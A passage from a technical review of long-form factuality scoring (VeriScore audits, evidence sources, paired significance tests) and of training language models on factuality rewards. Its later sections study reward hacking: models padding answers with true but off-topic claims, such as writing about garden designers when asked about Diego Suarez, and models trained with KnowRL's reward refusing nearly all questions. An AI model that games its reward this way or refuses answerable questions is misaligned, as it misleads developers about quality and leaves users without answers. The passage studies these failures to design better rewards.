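None of these averages corrects mistakes in the claims or in the verdicts. The 300-claim audit by Amatya and colleagues gives a rough idea of how common such mistakes are in VeriScore's output. Two annotators separately judged the same claims, 50 from each of six models. They saw the prompt, the sentence the claim came from and the search results, but not VeriScore's verdict. They could answer that the evidence supported the claim, that it didn't, or that they couldn't tell. Claims they couldn't decide on counted as unsupported.

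In the audit, where the annotators agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it had accepted and 65% of those it had rejected. Overall, it matched their shared verdicts 84% of the time, while the annotators matched each other only 78% of the time. This doesn't show that VeriScore is more reliable than a person, because the 84% figure excludes the claims on which the annotators disagreed, which are probably the hardest.

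The two error rates suggest how far the score might be off. If they applied to all the base model's biography claims, the true pooled precision would be

$$0.43 \times 0.97 + 0.57 \times 0.35 \approx 0.62$$

or 62% instead of 43%. This is only a rough correction. The sample contained equal numbers of accepted and rejected claims, and of relevant and irrelevant ones, so its error rates (and its 8% of non-claims) may not match those of ordinary output. The direction is more trustworthy than the size.

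This kind of bias does little to distort a ranking if it affects all models equally. Fifty claims per model are too few to check whether it does, so an audit meant to support a close comparison should sample more claims from the top two or three models.

### Changing the evidence

A verifier can judge the evidence correctly and still reject a true claim because the evidence is incomplete. When Amatya and colleagues rechecked the same claims with the same verifier, using only short passages from each subject's Wikipedia article, the base model's precision fell from 35.1% to 14.0%. FLAME and FactGRPO moved from below the base model to above it in precision, and FactGRPO's lead was statistically significant.

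The web supported nearly all the claims that Wikipedia supported, but Wikipedia supported only two fifths of the claims that the web did. Many of the claims that only the web supported are probably true details that an encyclopedia leaves out. Neither source is a fully reliable measure of truth, though. A web search can return pages about a different person with the same name, and passages of 25 words may be too short to confirm some claims that the full article supports. In the hand check, the Wikipedia verdicts were correct for 76% of accepted claims and 78% of rejected ones.

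*FactAlign (2024)* reports that replacing Google Search with a Wikipedia retriever had very little effect. Its counts of supported and unsupported claims correlated with SAFE's at 0.93 and 0.82. But a correlation can't rule out a change in level, because scores that all fall by twenty points still correlate perfectly with the originals. The retriever also searched many articles rather than just one. Amatya and colleagues tested the released FactAlign model with both kinds of evidence, and it beat its base model's F1@100 by 2.7 points with web search and 3.1 with a search of all Wikipedia. A difference between two models can persist when the evidence changes, but this has to be tested for each comparison.

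### Testing a difference between two models

Some prompts are much harder than others, and this variation can hide a real difference between models. A paired test removes much of it by comparing the two models' scores on each prompt. Suppose each model's scores have a standard deviation of 25 points across prompts, and the two models' scores correlate at 0.8. With 500 prompts per model, the 95% margin of error for the difference is about 3.1 points if the models answer different prompts and 1.4 points if they answer the same ones.

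Amatya and colleagues use a paired bootstrap. They draw prompts at random from the test set, with repeats allowed, until the sample is as large as the original set, then calculate the difference between the models' scores on that sample. They repeat this 10,000 times and take the middle 95% of the differences as the confidence interval. For the FactAlign model's gain of 2.7 points, the interval ran from 1.3 to 4.2.

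The program should draw whole answers rather than individual claims, even when the score is pooled. Claims from one answer tend to be right or wrong together, so treating 13,000 claims from 490 biographies as independent would make the interval far too narrow. Both models also need scores on the same prompts. Amatya and colleagues therefore removed a prompt from the whole table if one model failed to finish its answer. Removing every prompt that either model refused would make the comparison equally direct but limit it to questions that both models answered.

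Comparing several models with a baseline increases the risk that one difference looks significant by chance. Holm's correction reduces this risk by requiring smaller p-values. With five comparisons, the smallest p-value must be below 0.01 (0.05/5), the next below 0.0125 (0.05/4), and so on until one fails. Neither the correction nor the paired test removes the variation that comes from extracting the claims again.

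### What to report

The base model's biographies have a precision of 43% if the claims are pooled, 35% if the answers are averaged, 28% after relevance filtering and 14% against Wikipedia. A reader who sees only one of these figures can't tell how the model compares with a model from another paper. The following items make a score interpretable, and most require no extra work once the scoring is done.

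| Report | Distortion it exposes |
|---|---|
| Decomposer: prompt, examples and model version | A change in the counting rule that looks like a change in accuracy |
| Verifier, evidence source and search date | True claims rejected for lack of evidence |
| Average S and T per answer | High precision from very short answers, or a long answer's errors diluted by padding |
| Refusals and empty answers, counted separately | Gains from declining hard questions |
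| Averaging rule, with the other average alongside | A few long answers, or many short ones, deciding the result |
| Penalties, K and filters, with scores before and after | Gains or losses caused by a threshold or by removed claims |
| Scores from a second decomposer | A ranking that depends on how the text is split |
| Paired intervals on shared prompts | Chance differences, and models scored on different questions |
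| A hand check of claims and verdicts from each model | Non-claims in the count, and a verifier that is harsher on one model |

The second decomposer is the main extra expense. It should split the same answers, with the verifier and evidence held fixed, so that any change in the score comes from the splitting. In 2023, Min estimated that running FActScore cost about $1 per 100 sentences, or roughly $40 for 500 biographies of eight sentences each.

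Reporting several measures can reveal a trade-off that a single measure would miss. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart comparing GPT-5 models with earlier ones, gives the share of incorrect claims, the share of responses with a major error and the number of correct claims per response. A smaller share of gpt-5-main's claims were incorrect than of GPT-4o's (9.6% against 12.9%), but gpt-5-main made fewer correct claims per response (5.9 against 6.8).

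The most useful addition to a reported score is a file with every answer, its claims and their labels. Min and colleagues released one for twelve models, with verdicts from two verifiers. Other researchers can then switch between averages, remove a penalty or try another filter without paying to score the answers again.

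## Training a model on the score

Developers can also use a factuality score to train a model. The model writes answers, a program scores them, and training makes the model more likely to write answers like the high-scoring ones. Weaknesses in the score then matter more, because training pushes the model toward anything that raises the score, whether or not it improves the answers. Researchers call it reward hacking when the score rises but the quality it was supposed to measure does not.

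### Which claims raise the reward

Suppose an answer has T claims, S of them supported, and the model could add one more that the verifier will accept with probability q. The expected factual precision changes from S/T to (S + q)/(T + 1), and

$$\frac{S+q}{T+1} > \frac{S}{T} \quad \text{exactly when} \quad q > \frac{S}{T}$$

On average, adding a claim raises the score if its chance of being supported is higher than the answer's current precision, and deleting a claim raises the score if its chance is lower. Whether the claim answers the question makes no difference. A model can therefore raise its score by padding its answers with claims that are likely to be supported and leaving out doubtful ones, even if it learns no new facts.

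Some rewards use S/(T + 1) to avoid dividing by zero when an answer has no claims. An extra claim then helps when q > S/(T + 1), which is a lower threshold than S/T. The added 1 matters most for short answers. An answer with one claim, which is supported, scores 100% under S/T but only 50% under S/(T + 1), while an answer with 19 claims, all supported, still scores 95%.

For example, suppose a model could make ten claims about an obscure lawyer, with chances of 95%, 90%, 80%, 70% and so on down to 10%. It could also state general facts about the law, each with a 99% chance of being supported. These are the expected scores:

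| Answer | S/T | S/(T + 1) |
|---|---|---|
| All ten claims about the lawyer | 55% | 50% |
| The four safest claims about the lawyer | 84% | 67% |
| The safest claim about the lawyer | 95% | 48% |
| The four safest claims and 20 facts about the law | 96% | 93% |
| The safest claim and 20 facts about the law | 99% | 94% |

Without the facts about the law, S/(T + 1) is highest for an answer with four claims about the lawyer. Once those facts have raised the score to 94%, any claim about the lawyer with less than a 94% chance of counting toward S lowers the score. Padding therefore also makes uncertain claims about the lawyer more likely to lower the score.

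Chen and colleagues at Meta saw almost exactly this in an early experiment. When asked who Leon Wildes is, their model answered that he is an immigration attorney, offered information on immigration law, and then gave many correct facts about it.

### Shorter answers from earlier methods

FactTune, a method by Katherine Tian and colleagues, and FLAME, by Sheng-Chieh Lin and colleagues, both use direct preference optimization (DPO). In DPO, the model learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked as better. FactTune uses FActScore to decide which answer is better, and FLAME uses factual precision for prompts that ask for facts. Both methods are offline, meaning they collect and score the answers before DPO training starts.

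According to Chen and colleagues, many earlier studies found that optimizing precision made answers shorter and less detailed. One reason is that the more accurate answer in a training pair is often shorter because it leaves out false statements, so a model can learn from the pairs to write less. When Chen and colleagues used DPO themselves, they kept only pairs of answers whose lengths differed by at most about 10%.

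They also tried supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate chosen answers. For each prompt, they had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write ten answers and trained it on the one with the highest precision. Over six sets of questions, average precision rose from 45.0% to 55.9%, but the number of supported claims per answer fell from 23.5 to 17.5. Adding DPO raised precision to 67.8% and supported claims to 25.7. However, GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's only 37.8% of the time. A win rate of 50% would mean that neither model is better overall.

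Amatya and colleagues found a similar tradeoff when they rebuilt FLAME. Their version reproduced the gain in factuality but did not preserve helpfulness, as the original paper had reported FLAME did. Its win rate against a model with standard training was 37.7%, compared with the published 51.2%. They had to replace unreleased reward models and use a newer judge, which may explain part of the gap.

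### A reward for precision, detail and relevance

Chen and colleagues then used online reinforcement learning, which scores new answers as the model changes. They used a version of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model writes several answers to each prompt, four in this case. Training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

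The reward for a correctly formatted answer is

$$R = \frac{S}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+S) + \mu W$$

The first term is almost the same as precision. The second rewards detail, but each additional supported claim adds less than the one before. The last term rewards relevance, where W is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to one from a reference model, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ determine how much detail and relevance count. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

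Scoring answers during training also required a faster VeriScore. The team cut the time per answer from about two minutes to less than five seconds by processing claims and searches in parallel. For the final evaluation, they used the original VeriScore and replaced the much smaller training judge with GPT-4o. These precautions are sensible because a model can learn the quirks of the system that scores it.

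The table shows what happened when they changed the reward. All figures are averages over the six sets of questions.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
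| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

With the precision reward alone, the total number of claims fell from about 46 to 40, but the number of supported claims rose. The paper's introduction warns that a model rewarded only for factuality learns to write much shorter, less detailed answers, but this warning fits the earlier offline methods better. Dividing by T + 1 penalizes very short answers, which may partly explain why the answers here didn't lose more detail.

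Adding the detail term raised both precision and the number of supported claims. Compared with the precision reward alone, the average answer gained 8.3 supported claims and only 0.4 unsupported ones. This is suspicious, because a model that produces more claims about a subject usually has to include some it is less likely to get right. When Chen and colleagues looked more closely, they found that the model was adding general statements that were true but less relevant to the question.

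This change is surprisingly large, given how little the detail term contributes to the reward. Going from 30 to 38 supported claims adds only about 0.002 when λ is 0.01. Some of the difference could be chance variation between training runs, although the same weight also increased the number of supported claims when the reward included relevance.

With a larger λ, the model gains from adding less certain claims. If 30 of an answer's 40 claims are supported, another claim raises S/(T + 1) on average when its chance of being supported is above 73%. The detail term lowers this threshold to 72% with λ = 0.01 and to 65% with λ = 0.1.

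Adding the relevance term to the precision reward raised the win rate from 43.5% to 54.4% and lowered precision by only 1.6 points. Chen and colleagues chose this version as their main model. But the term adds at most 0.1 to the reward, and padding can add more than that. If 10 of an answer's 20 claims are supported, adding 30 claims that are certain to be supported raises S/(T + 1) from 0.48 to 0.78, three times the maximum relevance bonus. If 18 of the 20 are supported, the same padding adds only 0.08. The relevance term therefore protects least against padding on subjects where the model is least accurate, because padding raises the reward most there.

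### FactGRPO and the garden designers

Amatya and colleagues compared five training methods, including Chen and colleagues' method, which they call FactGRPO. All five started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and none clearly improved on it. The first FactGRPO run accidentally left out the relevance term, and some of its answers show reward hacking. Asked for a biography of Diego Suarez, the model wrote about garden designers in general and earned 0.93 for precision, about what an answer with 13 claims gets if all of them are supported. Another answer, supposedly about a humorist called Shaolin, described the Shaolin Temple in China and earned 0.84. A third earned 0.75 by explaining the origins of the names "Alexandre" and "Hohagen" without saying anything about Alexandre Hohagen. The average precision of biographies from this run was only 36%.

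The relevance term would only have withheld a bonus of 0.1, without changing these precision scores. The team repeated the training with the term included and got almost the same results. The judge preferred the new model's answers about a third of the time, so the term added only about 0.03 to the average reward.

Amatya and colleagues also found that the reward rises with the number of filler claims in a biography. This is strong evidence that the reward creates the wrong incentive, but weaker evidence that training changed the model. Long answers with many supported claims tend to have both a high S/(T + 1) and more filler, so the two could rise together even for a model never trained on the reward.

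Filler appears in 36% of FactGRPO's biographies, but the other methods that write long answers have rates at least as high. The paper doesn't list a separate percentage for the untrained model, but it reports the number of supported claims before and after relevance filtering. The difference is the average number of filler claims per answer.

| Model | Filler claims per biography | Share of supported claims | Filler claims per general answer | Share of supported claims |
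|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 1.4 | 12% | 4.0 | 20% |
| FLAME | 0.9 | 8% | 3.7 | 20% |
| FactAlign | 1.3 | 11% | 3.7 | 20% |
| KnowRL | 1.3 | 12% | 3.9 | 19% |
| FactGRPO | 1.1 | 11% | 4.4 | 25% |

On biographies, the untrained model wrote slightly more filler than any trained model. On general questions, FactGRPO wrote slightly more filler than the untrained model. The filter often removes relevant claims by mistake, so these figures probably all overstate the filler, but they give little reason to think that training caused most of it.

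The training was also much weaker than the original. It lasted 400 steps, about a tenth of the published number, and adjusted only a small set of added weights, called an adapter, instead of the whole model. The team trained each method once. FactGRPO's average reward rose only from 0.704 in the first 80 steps to 0.718 in the last 80, and its answers scored about the same as those of the supervised model it started from. Because the model hardly learned to raise its reward, it also had little chance to learn to hack it.

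### Whether ordinary training causes padding

These rewards certainly favor padding. That follows from the arithmetic, and the answer about garden designers is a real example. Models can also be trained to pad, as Jiang and colleagues showed by tuning them on examples of padding. But neither fact establishes that ordinary training for factuality makes models pad more than they already do.

The best evidence that it does comes from Chen and colleagues, who trained for longer and saw the win rate fall as precision rose. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for a different model, Qwen3-8B. Training with VeriScore as the reward lowered the model's score on AlpacaEval, a test in which a language model compares answers to general requests, from 54.7 to 42.2. The paper describes how models exploit VeriScore by adding correct but irrelevant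 information and by replacing informative details with broad, trivially true statements.

A falling win rate is only indirect evidence of padding, because a judge might also dislike an answer that is badly organized or leaves out something important. Amatya and colleagues measured filler directly and found no general increase, but they trained too briefly to rule one out.

These results suggest that a full training run on precision alone probably increases padding, at least for some models, but it is still unclear by how much. An experiment could measure the effect by counting the filler claims before and after such a run and having people check a sample of the claims labelled as filler.

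### Refusals and one-word answers

Rewards designed for short questions can push a model in the opposite direction. KnowRL gives +2 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and +1 for declining to answer. If the model has a probability p of being correct, the expected reward for trying is

$$2p - (1-p) = 3p - 1$$

Answering has a higher expected reward than refusing only if the model is more than two thirds sure, so a model that is 60% sure does better by refusing. In four of the KnowRL training runs by Amatya and colleagues, the model ended up refusing at least 97% of questions. In another run, they combined an initial supervised stage with the paper's settings, including a lower learning rate, and the refusal rate stayed near 0.2%. The reward encourages refusal, but whether the model ends up refusing nearly everything also depends on the training setup.

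FAITH has a more extreme problem with long answers. Its reward model learns from a rule that counts an answer as correct if the reference answer contains it, so part of a name can get full credit. After training, the model's biographies averaged three words, compared with 274 before training. They were already that short after the supervised stage, before the model received any reward, so the reward did not cause the drop in length. The likely cause is that the supervised stage used short reference answers as examples. The reward then offered little incentive for longer answers.

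Amatya and colleagues also used each method's reward to score the different models' answers. FLAME's reward was higher for the untrained model's answers than for FLAME's own. FactGRPO's reward was highest for FactGRPO's answers, but only because the other models didn't use the required format. A developer can run a similar check before training by scoring a few good, padded, evasive and very short answers and seeing which score highest.

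### All-or-nothing rewards

One alternative is to reward an answer only if it contains no errors. Suppose that the claims are independent and that each is error-free with probability q₁, q₂ and so on. The expected reward is then

$$q_1 \times q_2 \times \dots \times q_T$$

An all-or-nothing reward, given only when every claim in an answer is correct, removes the incentive to pad and strengthens the incentive to say less. Adding a claim that is certain to be true leaves the expected reward unchanged, while adding an uncertain one lowers it. An answer with 20 independent claims, each with a 95% chance of being right, has a 36% chance of earning the reward. With ten such claims the chance is 60%, and with five it is 77%.

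Chen, Asai and colleagues call their version binary retrieval-augmented reward (Binary RAR). A language model compares the whole answer with retrieved documents and gives the answer a reward of 1 if it finds no contradiction and 0 otherwise. The reward doesn't use a decomposer, so it also avoids the question of how to split the text. However, a false claim isn't penalized if the retrieved documents don't mention the subject.

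The training includes a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, to stop the model from simply writing very little. On biographies, Qwen3-8B went from 30.0 claims per answer to 13.6, but the number of correct claims hardly changed (8.8 before and 8.6 after). Its AlpacaEval score was 53.9, close to the original 54.7. In a separate test with a weaker penalty, the model wrote overly short, uninformative answers.

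Basing the reward on the whole answer matters. When the reward was instead 1 for any answer with a VeriScore above 0.5, answer quality still fell. This makes sense because padding can still push an answer with many errors over the threshold.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, also reward an answer only if every claim is supported, but they replace the penalty for drifting from the original model with a penalty of up to 0.2 for answers with too little information. The table gives their results for Qwen3-4B. In one version, the reward checked only the final answer, and in the other it also checked a summary of the model's reasoning. The last column is calculated from the other two.

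| Questions and training | Claims per answer | Supported | Supported claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, original model | 16.6 | 28.7% | 4.8 |
| Biographies, answer checked | 5.2 | 52.2% | 2.7 |
| Biographies, summary also checked | 8.0 | 75.7% | 6.1 |
| LongFact, original model | 22.6 | 89.9% | 20.3 |
| LongFact, answer checked | 11.2 | 96.2% | 10.8 |
| LongFact, summary also checked | 14.7 | 97.3% | 14.3 |

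Biographies improved when the reward also covered the summary, because the model dropped many false claims and made slightly more true ones. On LongFact, however, the original model was already about 90% accurate, so it had few errors to remove. Training raised accuracy by 6 or 7 points but removed 30% to 47% of the true claims.

The information penalty was probably too small to prevent this. An answer with five claims that are each 95% certain has an expected reward of 0.77, or 0.57 after the full penalty. An answer with 20 such claims has an expected reward of only 0.36, even with no penalty.

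Wang and colleagues tried two other ways of restoring detail. The first rewarded an answer when a judge found it more informative than the original model's. This had little effect on the number of claims, which they think was because the original answers contained so many errors that the judge preferred the shorter ones. The second rewarded the number of claims directly, which made answers longer but gave the lowest accuracy on all three of their long-answer tests.

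### Checklists of facts

A developer can reward a model for including particular facts rather than for the number of claims it makes. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* builds a checklist for each training question. The original model answers the question eight times, and a verifier checks the claims against Wikipedia. The supported claims, minus duplicates and unimportant items, form the checklist. The reward increases with the share of the checklist that an answer covers.

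Adding facts about garden designers doesn't help an answer cover a checklist about Diego Suarez. But the checklist doesn't cover errors on other topics, so the method adds a truthfulness reward. A small model, trained on claims that the verifier has already checked, estimates how likely each claim in the answer is to be true, and the reward is the average of these estimates. Neither part requires a web search during training.

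The table shows some of the results for Qwen2.5-14B. LongWiki is a set of questions based on Wikipedia articles, and recall is the recall term of F1@K, with K set to 32. The win rate is for LongFact.

| Reward | LongWiki recall | LongWiki precision | LongFact win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 66.1% | 43.5% | |
| Checklist only | 67.8% | 42.4% | 95.0% |
| Truthfulness only | 36.9% | 72.4% | 36.8% |
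| Both | 68.1% | 55.2% | 94.6% |

Training on the truthfulness reward alone nearly halved recall. Combining it with the checklist raised precision by about 12 points without lowering recall, a better balance than either reward achieved alone.

The high win rates are less impressive than they look, partly because the comparison is with a model that had not been trained to follow instructions and was guided only by ten examples. The checklist-only model also won 95% of its LongFact comparisons, even though its precision was slightly lower than the original model's. Judges can give little weight to factual errors. In an example from Chen, Asai and colleagues, correcting a factual mistake raised a judge's score by only 0.1 on a ten-point scale. Win rates are therefore useful for detecting irrelevant or unhelpful answers, but they should not replace a check of accuracy.

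The truthfulness reward has the same weakness as S/T. It is an average over all the claims in the answer, so adding claims that are certain but irrelevant raises it. The full reward also includes a length penalty and a term for general answer quality, which should discourage padding. But a length penalty applies equally to useful details and filler of the same length, so a strong penalty would also shorten good answers.

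Using a checklist without any measure of precision has the opposite problem. In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied rewards based on rubrics, which are lists of things a good answer should include. Models trained only to cover the rubric wrote longer answers with more unnecessary and incorrect content. On a set of medical questions, judges preferred the trained model to the original only 10.6% of the time.

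FORK, a proposed alternative, combines rubric coverage with the share of sentences that are both correct and necessary. It divides one unit of credit for each rubric item equally among the sentences that address that item. If four sentences make the same point, each gets a quarter of the credit. A sentence counts as necessary only if its total credit reaches a threshold set by a language model.

FORK's precision term reverses the incentive to pad. If 7 of 10 sentences are correct and necessary, the answer scores 70%. Adding ten true but irrelevant sentences lowers this score to 35% but would raise S/T. Removing filler from S but not from T can mislead as a measure of accuracy, but it makes sense as a reward because it trains the model to leave filler out.

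With FORK, the win rate on the medical questions rose to 68.0%. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, it was 74.1%, compared with 22.1% for the coverage reward. The answers covered about as much of the rubric and could be less than half as long. FORK's main weakness is its reliance on a grader to judge what is necessary. Ryu and colleagues found that the models they considered for this job agreed only moderately with stronger models about necessity, though more closely about factual correctness. A model trained with FORK could therefore learn to leave out useful background that the grader wrongly marks as unnecessary.

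### Training a model to leave out unreliable claims

*Only Say What You Know* uses the factuality score to prepare training examples instead of as a reward. Its method, calibration-aware generation, starts with a model's reasoning and final answer. VeriScore checks each step of the reasoning, and a program labels the step reliable or unreliable based on the share of its claims that are supported. GPT-5 then rewrites the final answer so that it relies only on the reliable steps. The model learns from these examples to label its own reasoning and leave doubtful material out of its answer.

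The paper compares this method with reinforcement learning on VeriScore and on Binary RAR. The scores are F1@K averaged over five sets of questions.

| Model | Original | VeriScore reward | Binary RAR | Calibration-aware generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5% | 68.0% | 68.1% | 71.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6% | 59.9% | 59.7% | 63.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6% | 65.2% | 65.8% | 69.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5% | 69.2% | 68.5% | 73.1% |

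Calibration-aware generation scores highest with every model. Adding a stage in which the smaller models learn from a larger one raises the scores to 66.1% for Qwen3-4B and 70.6% for Qwen3-8B. With the full method, the Qwen models' final answers are 56% to 63% shorter than before. Since F1@K also rewards the number of supported claims, the models must be removing mostly unsupported claims.

This method gives the model less opportunity to learn to pad its answers, because training never rewards it for finding new ways to raise the score. GPT-5 is also told not to add information while rewriting. But a reasoning step full of trivial truths would still be labelled "reliable", so filler already in an answer could survive. VeriScore both labels the training examples and measures the results, which may favour this method over Binary RAR. A comparison that counted relevant supported claims, or used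 human judges, would be more convincing.

Precision alone is a poor reward for training a model to write long answers. Where a good checklist is available, a reward that combines coverage with the share of claims that are both correct and relevant seems the most promising. Otherwise, an all-or-nothing reward with a strong enough penalty for drifting from the original model is simpler and leaves no incentive to pad. Either way, the developer should regularly read the answers that earn the highest rewards during training, because off-topic text is easy to spot there even when the average score looks good.
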